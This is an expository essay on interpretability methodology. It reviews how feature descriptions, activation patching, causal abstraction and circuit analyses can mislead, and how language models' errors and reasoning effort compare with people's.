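Language models can describe the features that a sparse autoencoder finds and then grade the descriptions, so researchers can score thousands of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score means that the model learned the feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

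To grade a feature, Llama 3.1 70B read passages that activated it and wrote a description. It then read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether those words activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and its randomised copies overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

A randomised network can't predict text, but it still responds to the same word in much the same way each time. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will be correct, even though the network's training didn't produce the feature. As a control, Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by feeding the trained model new random numbers for every occurrence of a word, and the scores fell almost to chance. Comparing the randomised copies only with chance would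 have made their features look like a success.

A simple measure of how many different words activate a feature did separate the networks. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight tokens. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract things than single words, but stayed low in the randomised models. Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may find learned features in trained models, but argue that a high average score doesn't show that they do. The same caution applies to the judge model's high score for neuron descriptions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

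### Necessary parts and dormant pathways

Because many features correspond to directions in the activations, researchers often patch only one direction in a layer. One method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer in the desired way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

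They illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes the three activations $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so the output always equals $x$. The third neuron does all the work. The first neuron also varies with $x$, but its weight of 0 means that it can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so its pathway is dormant.

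Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The first neuron differs by 4 between the two runs, and the second is the same in both. Patching along the combined direction adds half of that difference, 2, to each neuron. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, even though the third neuron still holds 1.

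Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The model uses whether the repeated name came first or second to avoid predicting that name. They searched for a direction that carries this information both in the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after them. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

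| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations can't affect its output. Activations can vary with the order of the names along many directions in these dimensions without having any effect. Removing the part of the layer's direction that lies in these dimensions eliminates most of the 46.7%, whereas removing the corresponding part of the residual stream direction makes little difference.

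The first row shows the necessity check. If the neurons carried information about which name came first to the rest of the model, replacing all of them should have pushed the model towards the wrong name, but it pushed the model slightly towards the right one. The layer might instead contain two signals that normally cancel and that the narrower patch separates. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they expect such a direction to exist in every layer of neurons between two parts that communicate.

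In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these effects illusions. Both sides agree that the third neuron determines the output of the three-neuron network. But when Wu and colleagues apply the test of removing the ineffective part to that neuron, only 20% of the original effect remains, so the test would wrongly reject it.

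That figure depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the one that remains here is shorter. Rescaling it restores the full effect, since the activations become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues write, incorrectly, that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction also regains its full effect after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output. The example is therefore too small for the test to tell the two directions apart, so the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

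There, Wu and colleagues point out that the direction among the neurons flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they see as a failure to find anything. In their own work they often flip far more. But counting flips can hide a large effect. GPT-2's logit difference averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing it by 46.7% leaves about 1.9, or odds of 6 to 1. The right name is still more likely, but three parts with this effect would together usually change the answer.

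Wu and colleagues also argue that these effects are real facts about the network and worth discovering. That is true for anyone who wants to control a model. Makelov and colleagues use dormant pathways to explain why editing a layer's weights can change a model's output about a fact even if the layer doesn't store that fact. But a dormant pathway would mislead someone who wants to know how the model produced its original answer, because the pathway was inactive at the time.

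The necessity check can also make a useful part look unnecessary. Backup heads can take over from an ablated head, and the change itself may alter how the model works. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, add three-digit numbers in written steps such as 111 + 400 = 511 and 511 + 30 = 541. When they changed a digit in one step, for example from 511 to 611, the result that followed matched the change only 39.3% of the time on average.

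When the model was free to continue, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, so it was not simply ignoring the steps. For one of the steps, they also patched activations instead of changing the text. Patches in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, usually produced the altered result, while earlier or later patches usually produced the original. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then uses other information. Late patches might fail simply because the model has already computed the answer. But if the explanation for the early layers is right, a model may rely on a step in ordinary use and stop relying on it when someone alters that step.

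### Parts that are not sufficient alone

A part of a model may be necessary to a computation but contribute only a small share of it. Earlier research on the John and Mary sentences had found that heads 6 and 10 in layer 8 determine which name came first. Wu and colleagues searched for a direction in the combined output of the layer's heads, leaving out one head at a time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 worsened the result most, as expected from the earlier explanation.

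They then tested the heads on their own. Head 6 produced the expected change of name 0% of the time, and heads 6 and 10 together did so less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the whole layer's attention output. The result was similar for the strongest name-mover head. It mattered more than any other head in its layer but had no success alone, and it took up to 11 heads to do about as well as the full layer.

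An explanation that mentions only the two or three most important heads is therefore incomplete, although the zeros don't mean that those heads do nothing. A head that supplied a third of the signal could change the logits a lot without changing any answers, as with the 4.2% above. Measuring changes in both the logits and the answers would help to distinguish a head that contributes part of the signal from one that contributes none.

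### Several explanations for one network

A part can pass both checks and still have more than one explanation. The simplest example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it from simpler operations:

| $a$ | $b$ | At least one | Both | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
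| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One circuit can compute whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true by subtracting "both" from "at least one", and another can do it by adding "only $a$" and "only $b$". A network could have a neuron for each of these four values and add the results of the two circuits, giving 2 for yes and 0 for no. If we count anything above 0.5 as yes, either pair of neurons gives the right answer without the other. Two researchers who each found a different pair could both show that theirs was sufficient, even though neither pair is necessary.

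The same neurons can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. One neuron holds $a + b$, another is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is the first neuron minus twice the second. One researcher might say the first neuron represents "at least one input is 1" when it is above 0. Another might say it represents "exactly one input is 1" when it equals 1, so it already contains the answer. Both interpretations fit all four input pairs.

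Patching can distinguish the two interpretations. If we run the network on 0 and 1 but replace the first neuron's value with its value from a run on 1 and 1, that value changes from 1 to 2 and the output becomes 2, which counts as yes. The first interpretation predicts yes, because "at least one" is still true and "both" is still false, whereas the second predicts no.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such tests always leave a single explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. At this size, they could list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

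Both strategies produced more than one explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that fit its activations. When Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm instead, they used interchange interventions. In each one, they copied an intermediate value from one run of the algorithm into another, copied the matching activations between runs of the network, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. They tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and each got a perfect score in more than one place in the network.

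These networks are tiny, so the result doesn't tell us how many explanations of a language model would pass. But researchers can't list all the candidates for a model like that, and finding one that passes is much easier than showing that no other would.

### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions rest on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the mapping, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that each possible output has some pattern of activations that can produce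 it.

A complicated enough mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps can make the two match even if the network doesn't use the algorithm. Suppose a network adds 47 and 28, and this sum produces its own pattern of activations. The mapping could recognise the pattern, look up whether column addition carries a 1 for that sum, and label the pattern "carry". When a researcher changes the label to "no carry", the mapping could select a pattern that makes the network output 65. The network would then match column addition perfectly, but only because the mapping did the carrying. A probe that adds the digits itself causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

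Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. When the mappings were flexible, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions for the John and Mary task. The smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm for it.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, which can rotate and combine activations but can't act as lookup tables. They are assuming that networks store information linearly, which may be wrong for some kinds of information. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that represents numbers in language models as evidence that some representations are not linear. More complicated mappings could reveal such information, but there is no principled limit on how complicated they should be.

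In those experiments, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score as training went on. A researcher could therefore check an explanation by fitting mappings of the same complexity to the trained model and to a copy with random weights. If both score 100%, the score is not evidence of what the trained model learned. If only the trained model does, its organisation must have contributed to the score, although another algorithm might still fit equally well.

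### Is one explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic defence that an explanation only needs to predict what the model does or help people change it. An engineer who wants to stop a model giving a wrong answer may not care which of two descriptions is right if both identify the neuron to change. Different explanations can also be compatible because they describe different levels, as with the heuristics and circles that language models use for addition. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

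Another defence is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. This helps against a mapping that works like a lookup table, but it doesn't help choose between the two XOR circuits. If the available operations are "and", "or" and "and not", both circuits need three. One might look simpler with a different set of basic operations, but then the result would depend on which set we chose.

Usefulness is a better defence, but its strength depends on what the explanation is used for. The two XOR circuits give the same outputs for two inputs. With three inputs, "at least one but not all" gives yes for 1, 1 and 0, while "one without the others" gives no. Someone predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar case therefore has to choose between explanations that worked equally well in familiar ones.

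### Predicting new behaviour

The most direct way to choose between explanations is to find an input where they disagree, write down what each predicts, and then run the model. This check would have helped with another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, in which they used a single pair of facts to look for a direction that changes which fact a model recalls. Wu and colleagues object that the direction need not represent anything about facts in general, because it only has to produce one particular answer. They recommend finding a direction from many examples and testing it on others.

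Few researchers test whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behaviour on new kinds of input. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) mentions two attempts from 2025. Victoria Li and colleagues studied attention patterns in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, while Jing Huang and colleagues used internal circuitry in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The difference matters because an attention pattern that is only correlated with a behaviour may stop being correlated with it on new inputs.

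An explanation could also predict what happens in a different model. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models work alike without first explaining how either works. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If the models work alike, a variant of one should resemble the other model about as often as it resembles the model it came from. A score of 1 means the test can't distinguish the two models, and 0 means it always can.

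To check the score, the researchers wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count its members. They turned each program into 100 transformers, all of which were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was little help in telling which method a transformer used. The new score was high for transformers that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 among transformers that sort, but only 0.01 between those that sort and those that count.

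Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John and Mary task, where earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. The average was 0.13 between families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times its size. However, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts belonged to the circuit before they could alter the others, so someone still has to find the circuit first. The method also compares activations on familiar sentences and doesn't test whether the models will make the same mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

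### The AIMO challenge

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is an annual contest for systems that solve hard mathematics problems. In the new AIMO Interpretability Challenge, entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and they compete to predict whether the model will still be right after such changes. The changes include new names, typing errors, irrelevant information and a different subject with the same mathematics. The correct prediction is failure if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong.

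For each problem, the organisers write a program that computes the answer from the numbers in the question. For a problem that asks for a length in a triangle with given sides, the program can produce as many new triangles and answers as they need. GSM-Symbolic uses the same method on much easier questions. The organisers give examples where a change had a large effect. In one example, GPT-5.2 solved a problem 100% of the time in its original wording and 60% when it was reworded. These results are not typical, because the organisers chose the examples to show that the changes can work.

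The plan is to use 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems with at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. If the 240 test cases were independent, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. They are not independent, because they share 30 problems and a few models, so small differences between the top entries may not be meaningful.

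The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* scheduled a warm-up phase for early July 2026, an entry deadline of 25 October and a final leaderboard for 1 December. The organisers published scores in advance for two simple baselines on a sample of the data. A probe on the model's activations predicted robustness with 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier that used the model's confidence while it reasoned got 69.2%. Guessing would get 50%. The reported uncertainties were 7.5 and 10.1 points respectively, so the probe is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

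Confidence did better. A model may assign lower confidence to an answer it reached by an unreliable method, but the confidence score doesn't reveal the method. The rules also allow entrants to use token probabilities and other statistics that require no understanding of the model's mechanism. Štefánik and colleagues would still learn which methods help people choose a reliable model. But to show that an explanation is correct, an entry would have to do better than confidence alone because of the mechanism it had identified.

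### Explanations that sound right

All five checks apply only to explanations that somebody has proposed. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test, so researchers usually test a few that occur to them, and these tend to be ones that people use. For a model that adds, column addition would be an obvious candidate, but few people would think of averaging points on a circle. A familiar algorithm can therefore be accepted because nobody tested the strongest alternative. Méloux and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people prefer a single coherent explanation to several conflicting ones, so a researcher who finds one may stop looking too early.

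The first explanation of the cat-and-car neuron used ordinary names for objects, but the shape those objects share described it better. Researchers are less likely to make this mistake if they include at least one unfamiliar rival explanation from the start. A researcher who suspects that a model uses column addition could also test a rotation, a set of separate rules for number ranges, and whatever formula an automatic search finds for the activations. Another team could propose explanations without knowing which one the first team favours.

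It also helps to write down the predictions before running the experiment, along with the results that would count against the favoured explanation. Otherwise, almost any outcome can seem to fit. For example, if a researcher expects ablating the "carry" direction to change the model's answer from 75 to 65, but the model answers 74, the researcher may be tempted to decide that the direction represents a slightly different kind of carry. Reporting how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves unexplained makes such adjustments easier to notice.

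People can grade explanations blind. The researcher mixes descriptions of features from the trained model with descriptions of features from a randomised copy, then asks the graders which ones reflect something the model learned. If the graders choose descriptions from the randomised copy as often as those from the trained model, they are responding to how sensible a description sounds.

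## Comparing a model's errors with people's

Different methods tend to fail on different problems, so a model that works the way people do should fail on the same problems they do. Researchers can check this without examining the model's internals if they know how many mistakes two unrelated solvers would share by chance and how many two people share.

### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa for this purpose. The model and the people answer exactly the same items, and the researcher records only whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, is the share of items that both solvers get right or both get wrong. Two solvers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors have nothing to do with each other should still agree on a share of

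$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the room left for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two solvers are each 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. On 100 items, each solver makes 20 mistakes, and they both get 12 of the same items wrong, compared with 4 expected by chance.

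The comparison needs items that are neither too easy nor too hard. If two solvers each miss only 2 items in 100, a single shared mistake raises kappa from about 0 to about 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary for two solvers to share a strategy, but not sufficient. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, are two standard programs for sorting a list that always produce the same output by different steps. Similar errors are necessary only when the errors are systematic. Two people who add in columns and occasionally forget a carry at random use the same method, yet their kappa will be near 0. Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate systematic errors from slips.

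People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can match them. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a 2026 study of vision models, compared ten people in all 45 possible pairs. Kappa averaged 0.489, but it ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with an average kappa of 0.45 against these people would be about as close to them as they are to each other. A researcher who tested only two of them could have set the standard far too low or too high.

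Researchers often compare a model with the average of many people, and this can be easier to match than one person, because individual slips cancel out. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that kappa then becomes a rescaled covariance:

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m, p)}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $m$ is 1 for each item the model gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, and $p$ is the share of people who get that item right. Kappa and the correlations other researchers report therefore measure much the same thing, which is whether the model tends to fail on the same items as people.

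Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to test sixteen standard image-recognition networks and found that the networks agreed with each other more than people did. The networks' kappa with people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Newer vision models agree with people more, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025). Language models have come even closer to people in some kinds of everyday reasoning.

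### Coffee, stew and a stove

In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and his colleagues reported that language models show content effects on syllogisms and on Wason's card task, the puzzle about vowels and even numbers. Like people, the models did better when the subject matter supported the valid answer. This similarity is in averages over groups of problems, so a model could show it without getting the same individual problems wrong as people do.

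Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people and models on individual questions about everyday cause and effect. The June version covered 25 models, and the October revision covered 46. The 142 human participants each answered 55 two-option questions and averaged 71% correct. In one question, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant must say whether the painting is now north or south of him. It is still north, but people got only about half of such questions right. They did better (61%) when the question was about a distant city.

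The questions fell into 11 categories, each with two framings. People and models were either given the cause and asked for the outcome, or the reverse. That makes 22 averages for people and 22 for each model. The best-fitting model was Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, whose averages had a correlation of 0.89 with people's.

People's mistakes were fairly consistent. Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group some questions twice, and people who got a question wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again. Simple word associations did not explain the match with models either. The strength of a model's preference for the right answer predicted people's accuracy almost as well after the researchers controlled for how common the question's three-word sequences were and how low a probability GPT-2 gave the text.

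The correlation of 0.89 is based on only 22 points, so its usual 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.95. Picking the best of 46 models also pushes the figure up. Averaging over a category hides differences between the model and people on individual questions. In the June version, the best-fitting open model had a category-level correlation of 0.84, but its scores explained only 28% of the variation in people's accuracy between questions, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.53.

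A follow-up experiment with 175 more participants used questions that differ in a single noun. In one of its six templates, a food or drink is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Participants choose whether the food gets warmer or colder. Studdiford and Lupyan count "colder" as correct because the food isn't on the stove. Accuracy was 79% for coffee and under 1% for stew, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

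Studdiford and Lupyan argue that someone reasoning with an abstract model of the situation would ignore the noun, and that sensitivity to it is a sign of pattern matching, in which the whole content of the question prompts the answer. However, the noun may matter to a careful reasoner. People seldom turn on a stove for no reason, so if there is a stew in the room, Ali is probably about to heat it. Coffee on a table has usually just been poured and is cooling. A steak, which the same template includes, would get warmer on the table if it came straight from the fridge. A reasoner with an excellent model of kitchens could therefore answer "warmer" for stew and "colder" for coffee.

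Some other answers that the researchers count as correct are also doubtful. In one question, Ali bumps a wine glass, the wine spills on the floor, and the participant must say where the glass was. The official answer is the floor, but only 27% of people chose it, and Gemma 3 27B also strongly preferred the table. The table is plausible, since wine from a glass knocked off a table does spill on the floor. In another question, Ali throws a bowling ball that was close to him. The official answer is that the ball is still close to him, but fewer than 10% of people agreed. The model and the participants make the "same error" on such questions, but any solver that understood the sentences might make it too.

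Telling people and models why Ali turned on the stove would help distinguish two explanations of their errors. If he turned it on to boil an egg, a reader has no reason to assume that he is about to heat the stew. Accuracy on questions about the stew should then rise sharply if the errors came from guessing Ali's purpose, and much less if they came from a habitual link between stoves and hot stew.

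### Removing the heads that respond to content

Behaviour alone can't show whether the models match patterns, so Studdiford and Lupyan also examined their attention heads. For each question, they wrote three versions with a wording change that keeps the right answer the same, such as "statue" for "painting", and three with a change that alters it, such as "South" for "North". They then patched a head's activations from each version into a run on the original question and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. Heads that respond mainly to the first kind of change are content-sensitive, and heads that respond mainly to the second are abstraction-sensitive.

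They then ablated the two kinds of head separately in 15 open-weight models, and ablated random heads for comparison. The table compares how the models performed without their content-sensitive heads with how they performed without the other heads.

| Effect of ablating content-sensitive heads | Compared with random heads | Compared with abstraction-sensitive heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, 15 models | −0.12 | −0.14 |
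| Logit difference, 15 models | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| Correlation with people, Gemma 4 12B | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Logit difference, Gemma 4 12B | +0.65 | −0.42 |

Ablating the content-sensitive heads made the models resemble people less. But it also made them less accurate across the 15 models, and a damaged model should resemble people less whatever the damaged part was doing. General damage is an unlikely explanation for Gemma 4 12B, because ablating its content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation with people even though it hurt the logit difference less than ablating random heads did.

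The abstraction-sensitive heads respond to words such as "North" that determine the right answer, but oddly, ablating them reduced accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads across the 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan would expect this if the models rely mostly on content. Alternatively, the models may handle the structure of a question with neurons, or backup heads may have compensated for the ablated ones.

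On the questions that differ in one noun, the effect on Gemma 4 12B was much larger. Ablating its content-sensitive heads lowered the correlation with people by 0.61 more than ablating random heads did. But much of this follows from the design. The 16 versions of the stove question have the same structure and the same official answer, so only parts of the model that respond to the noun can make its answers rise and fall with people's. Removing those parts must weaken the match, however people arrive at their answers. The match before ablation is more interesting, because the design does not guarantee that a model will do worse on stew than on coffee, as people do.

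The inference from the model to people is weaker still. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning in both the model and people is more like pattern matching than like using an abstract world model, but the ablations were done only on the model. In the June version, they predicted people's accuracy from how widely the most influential heads spread their attention. These heads predicted it better than random numbers did, but not significantly better than heads chosen at random from the same model. This suggests that information about which questions people find hard is widespread in the network, so finding it in a particular head is little evidence that people have anything similar.

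### Stronger models and copied mistakes

If shared errors come from the only practical way to reason about everyday life, better reasoners should make them too. In the June results, DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, but neither was among the models that matched people best. These stronger models may use the same process as people with fewer lapses, or they may use a different one.

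Part of the mismatch between a model's errors and people's comes from their different accuracies. Suppose a person is 71% accurate, a model is 90% accurate, and the person misses every question the model misses. Their mistakes overlap as much as possible, but they agree on only 81% of questions. Chance agreement would be 66.8%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, can't exceed 0.43 at these accuracies. To compare a stronger model's errors fairly, researchers need to give it harder questions that lower its accuracy to about the level people reach on easier ones, but then the model and the people are answering different questions.

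GPT-5.2's weights are not public, so Studdiford and Lupyan could not check whether it has content-sensitive heads or what they do. The conclusion about mechanisms does not cover GPT-5.2 because all 15 models in the ablation experiment are open-weight, even though a strong model that resembles people less would test the conclusion best.

Models could also acquire human errors from human text. When two exam papers contain the same odd mistakes, one pupil probably copied from the other, and the mistakes don't show that the two think alike. Language models train on a lot of writing by people who misjudge directions and assume that a lit stove heats whatever is nearby. A model that predicts this writing well will tend to reproduce their judgements, whether or not it uses the process that led people to them.

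Controlling for GPT-2's predictions and for common word sequences excludes only the simplest kind of copying. A larger model can learn that people writing about stew usually mean to heat it, and apply this to a sentence it has never seen, so wholly new questions don't exclude this kind of copying either. A better test would use invented objects and rules that nobody has written about, teach them to people and models through the same examples, and see whether both make the same mistakes.

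### Gathering evidence and using it

Another approach is to divide a task into parts and see where people and models each lose points. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to find the 90% button. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then makes a final choice. In some rounds, one or more buttons are unavailable.

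The mathematics of the game is simple enough to calculate perfect play. Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the special one. If button A shows red on the first press, the chance that it is A rises to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.375$$

If A shows green, the chance falls to 0.1/1.6, or about 6%, so one green is much more informative than one red. The best strategy is to always press the available button with the highest chance, then choose the most likely one at the end. Even this succeeds only 67.8% of the time, because the evidence is often misleading.

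Guiomar and colleagues separated gathering evidence from using it by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would have chosen correctly after seeing the results of each player's presses. The gap between 67.8% and that figure is what the player lost by pressing the wrong buttons, and the gap between that figure and the player's actual score is what the player lost by misusing the evidence. For example, a player who scores 61%, but whose presses would have allowed 65%, lost 2.8 percentage points gathering evidence and 4 using it.

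The researchers recruited 50 people, 46 of whom completed all 100 games. People were right about 61% of the time, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well. But every model lost more than people did in gathering evidence, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition. A model that equals people overall must therefore use its evidence better than they do, which total scores alone would not show.

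Extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it acts, mostly helped models use evidence. In the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested with both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the loss from misusing evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points and the loss from gathering it poorly by 3.0. The poor gathering wasn't due to a lack of effort, since GPT-OSS-20B wrote more when deciding which button to press than when making its final choice.

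This comparison requires some caution because people played with a graphical display, while the models read text. The display also stopped people from pressing unavailable buttons, which models sometimes tried to do. The pattern remained after the games with such attempts were removed.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted parameters to each player's choices, including how much weight the player gave to older evidence. They found that extended reasoning made the way models accumulate evidence more human-like. They also found activations in GPT-OSS-20B that track the fitted quantities. This links the fit to the model's internals only by correlation, and a similar fit for people would not show that the brain computes those quantities the same way. The parameters are most useful as hypotheses to test by intervention. If an activation holds the model's running belief about button A, changing it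 should change which button the model presses next.

### Problems that take longer

Response times can reveal similarities between models and people that don't show up in right and wrong answers. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 writes longer chains of thought on problems that people take longer to solve. Studdiford and Lupyan, using their own questions, found that R1 wrote more on those that people more often got wrong.

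Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended the comparison to abduction, or choosing the best explanation for some observations. In one item, the observations are that Alec works at a renaissance fair and that later "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The participant has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance, and the official answer is the phone. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form doesn't reveal how hard it is. With syllogisms, by contrast, a model might learn that certain forms are hard and write more whenever it meets one, without doing any more reasoning.

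The study had 120 participants and 160 items, and about 30 people answered each item. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur corrected for length before comparing people's response times with the number of tokens each model wrote. The correlation was strongest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.55. It was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The difference between the two DeepSeek models was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that training for reasoning makes a model's effort more like a person's.

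Arthur also estimated how much of the variation in people's response times any model could explain, given the noise. Comparing one half of the participants with the other gave a reliability of 0.861. GPT-OSS-120B explained 30.3% of the variation, which is 35% of what a model could explain, so most of the predictable variation has some other source.

Noise in a model's output also lowers its measured correlation with people. A single run of GPT-OSS-20B had a correlation of 0.41 with people. When Arthur let the model's output vary randomly and averaged 25 runs, the correlation rose to 0.55. Researchers who average across thirty people but run the model only once will underestimate the similarity.

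The models and the participants also tended to make mistakes on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems rather than recalling memorised answers, since recall should have given nearly perfect scores. He accepts that the models may still have seen some of the items in training. The errors are evidence against complete memorisation, but they don't establish reasoning. When people do no better than chance at choosing between two explanations, the item may be ambiguous. For example, performers might also have to disguise Alec jumping up in front of everyone as part of the act.

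Several published replies to the earlier study by de Varda and colleagues raised objections that also apply here. Vankov and colleagues argued that correlations without causation don't support claims that people and models reason alike. Hu questioned whether the length of a chain of thought measures effort at all. Arthur presents the match as an empirical regularity that may reflect similar constraints, and makes no claim about mechanism. His reading is right, because harder problems take almost any solver longer. A person and a computer would both need more time for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks than with five, even if they used different algorithms.

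### From shared errors to shared computation

A match between a model's errors and people's is stronger evidence of a shared method when the match would be unlikely without one. Suppose a model matches people as closely as they match each other, and that this would happen 90% of the time if the model used people's method and 60% of the time if it did not, because ambiguous questions and training on human text also produce shared errors. The match should then raise the probability of a shared method from 50% to only 60%. If better questions cut the chance of a misleading match from 60% to 10%, the same result would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

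None of these studies makes a misleading match that unlikely. They show that some language models predict which everyday problems people find hard, often much better than chance. This can help identify where users will miss a model's mistakes, since people are least likely to catch errors they would make themselves. The results are not enough to show that people and models perform the same computation.

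Comparing the wrong answers that people and a model give can be more informative than comparing which questions they miss. Studdiford and Lupyan's questions each have two options, so everyone who misses a question gives the same wrong answer. Open-ended problems, such as long sums, would let researchers compare wrong answers.

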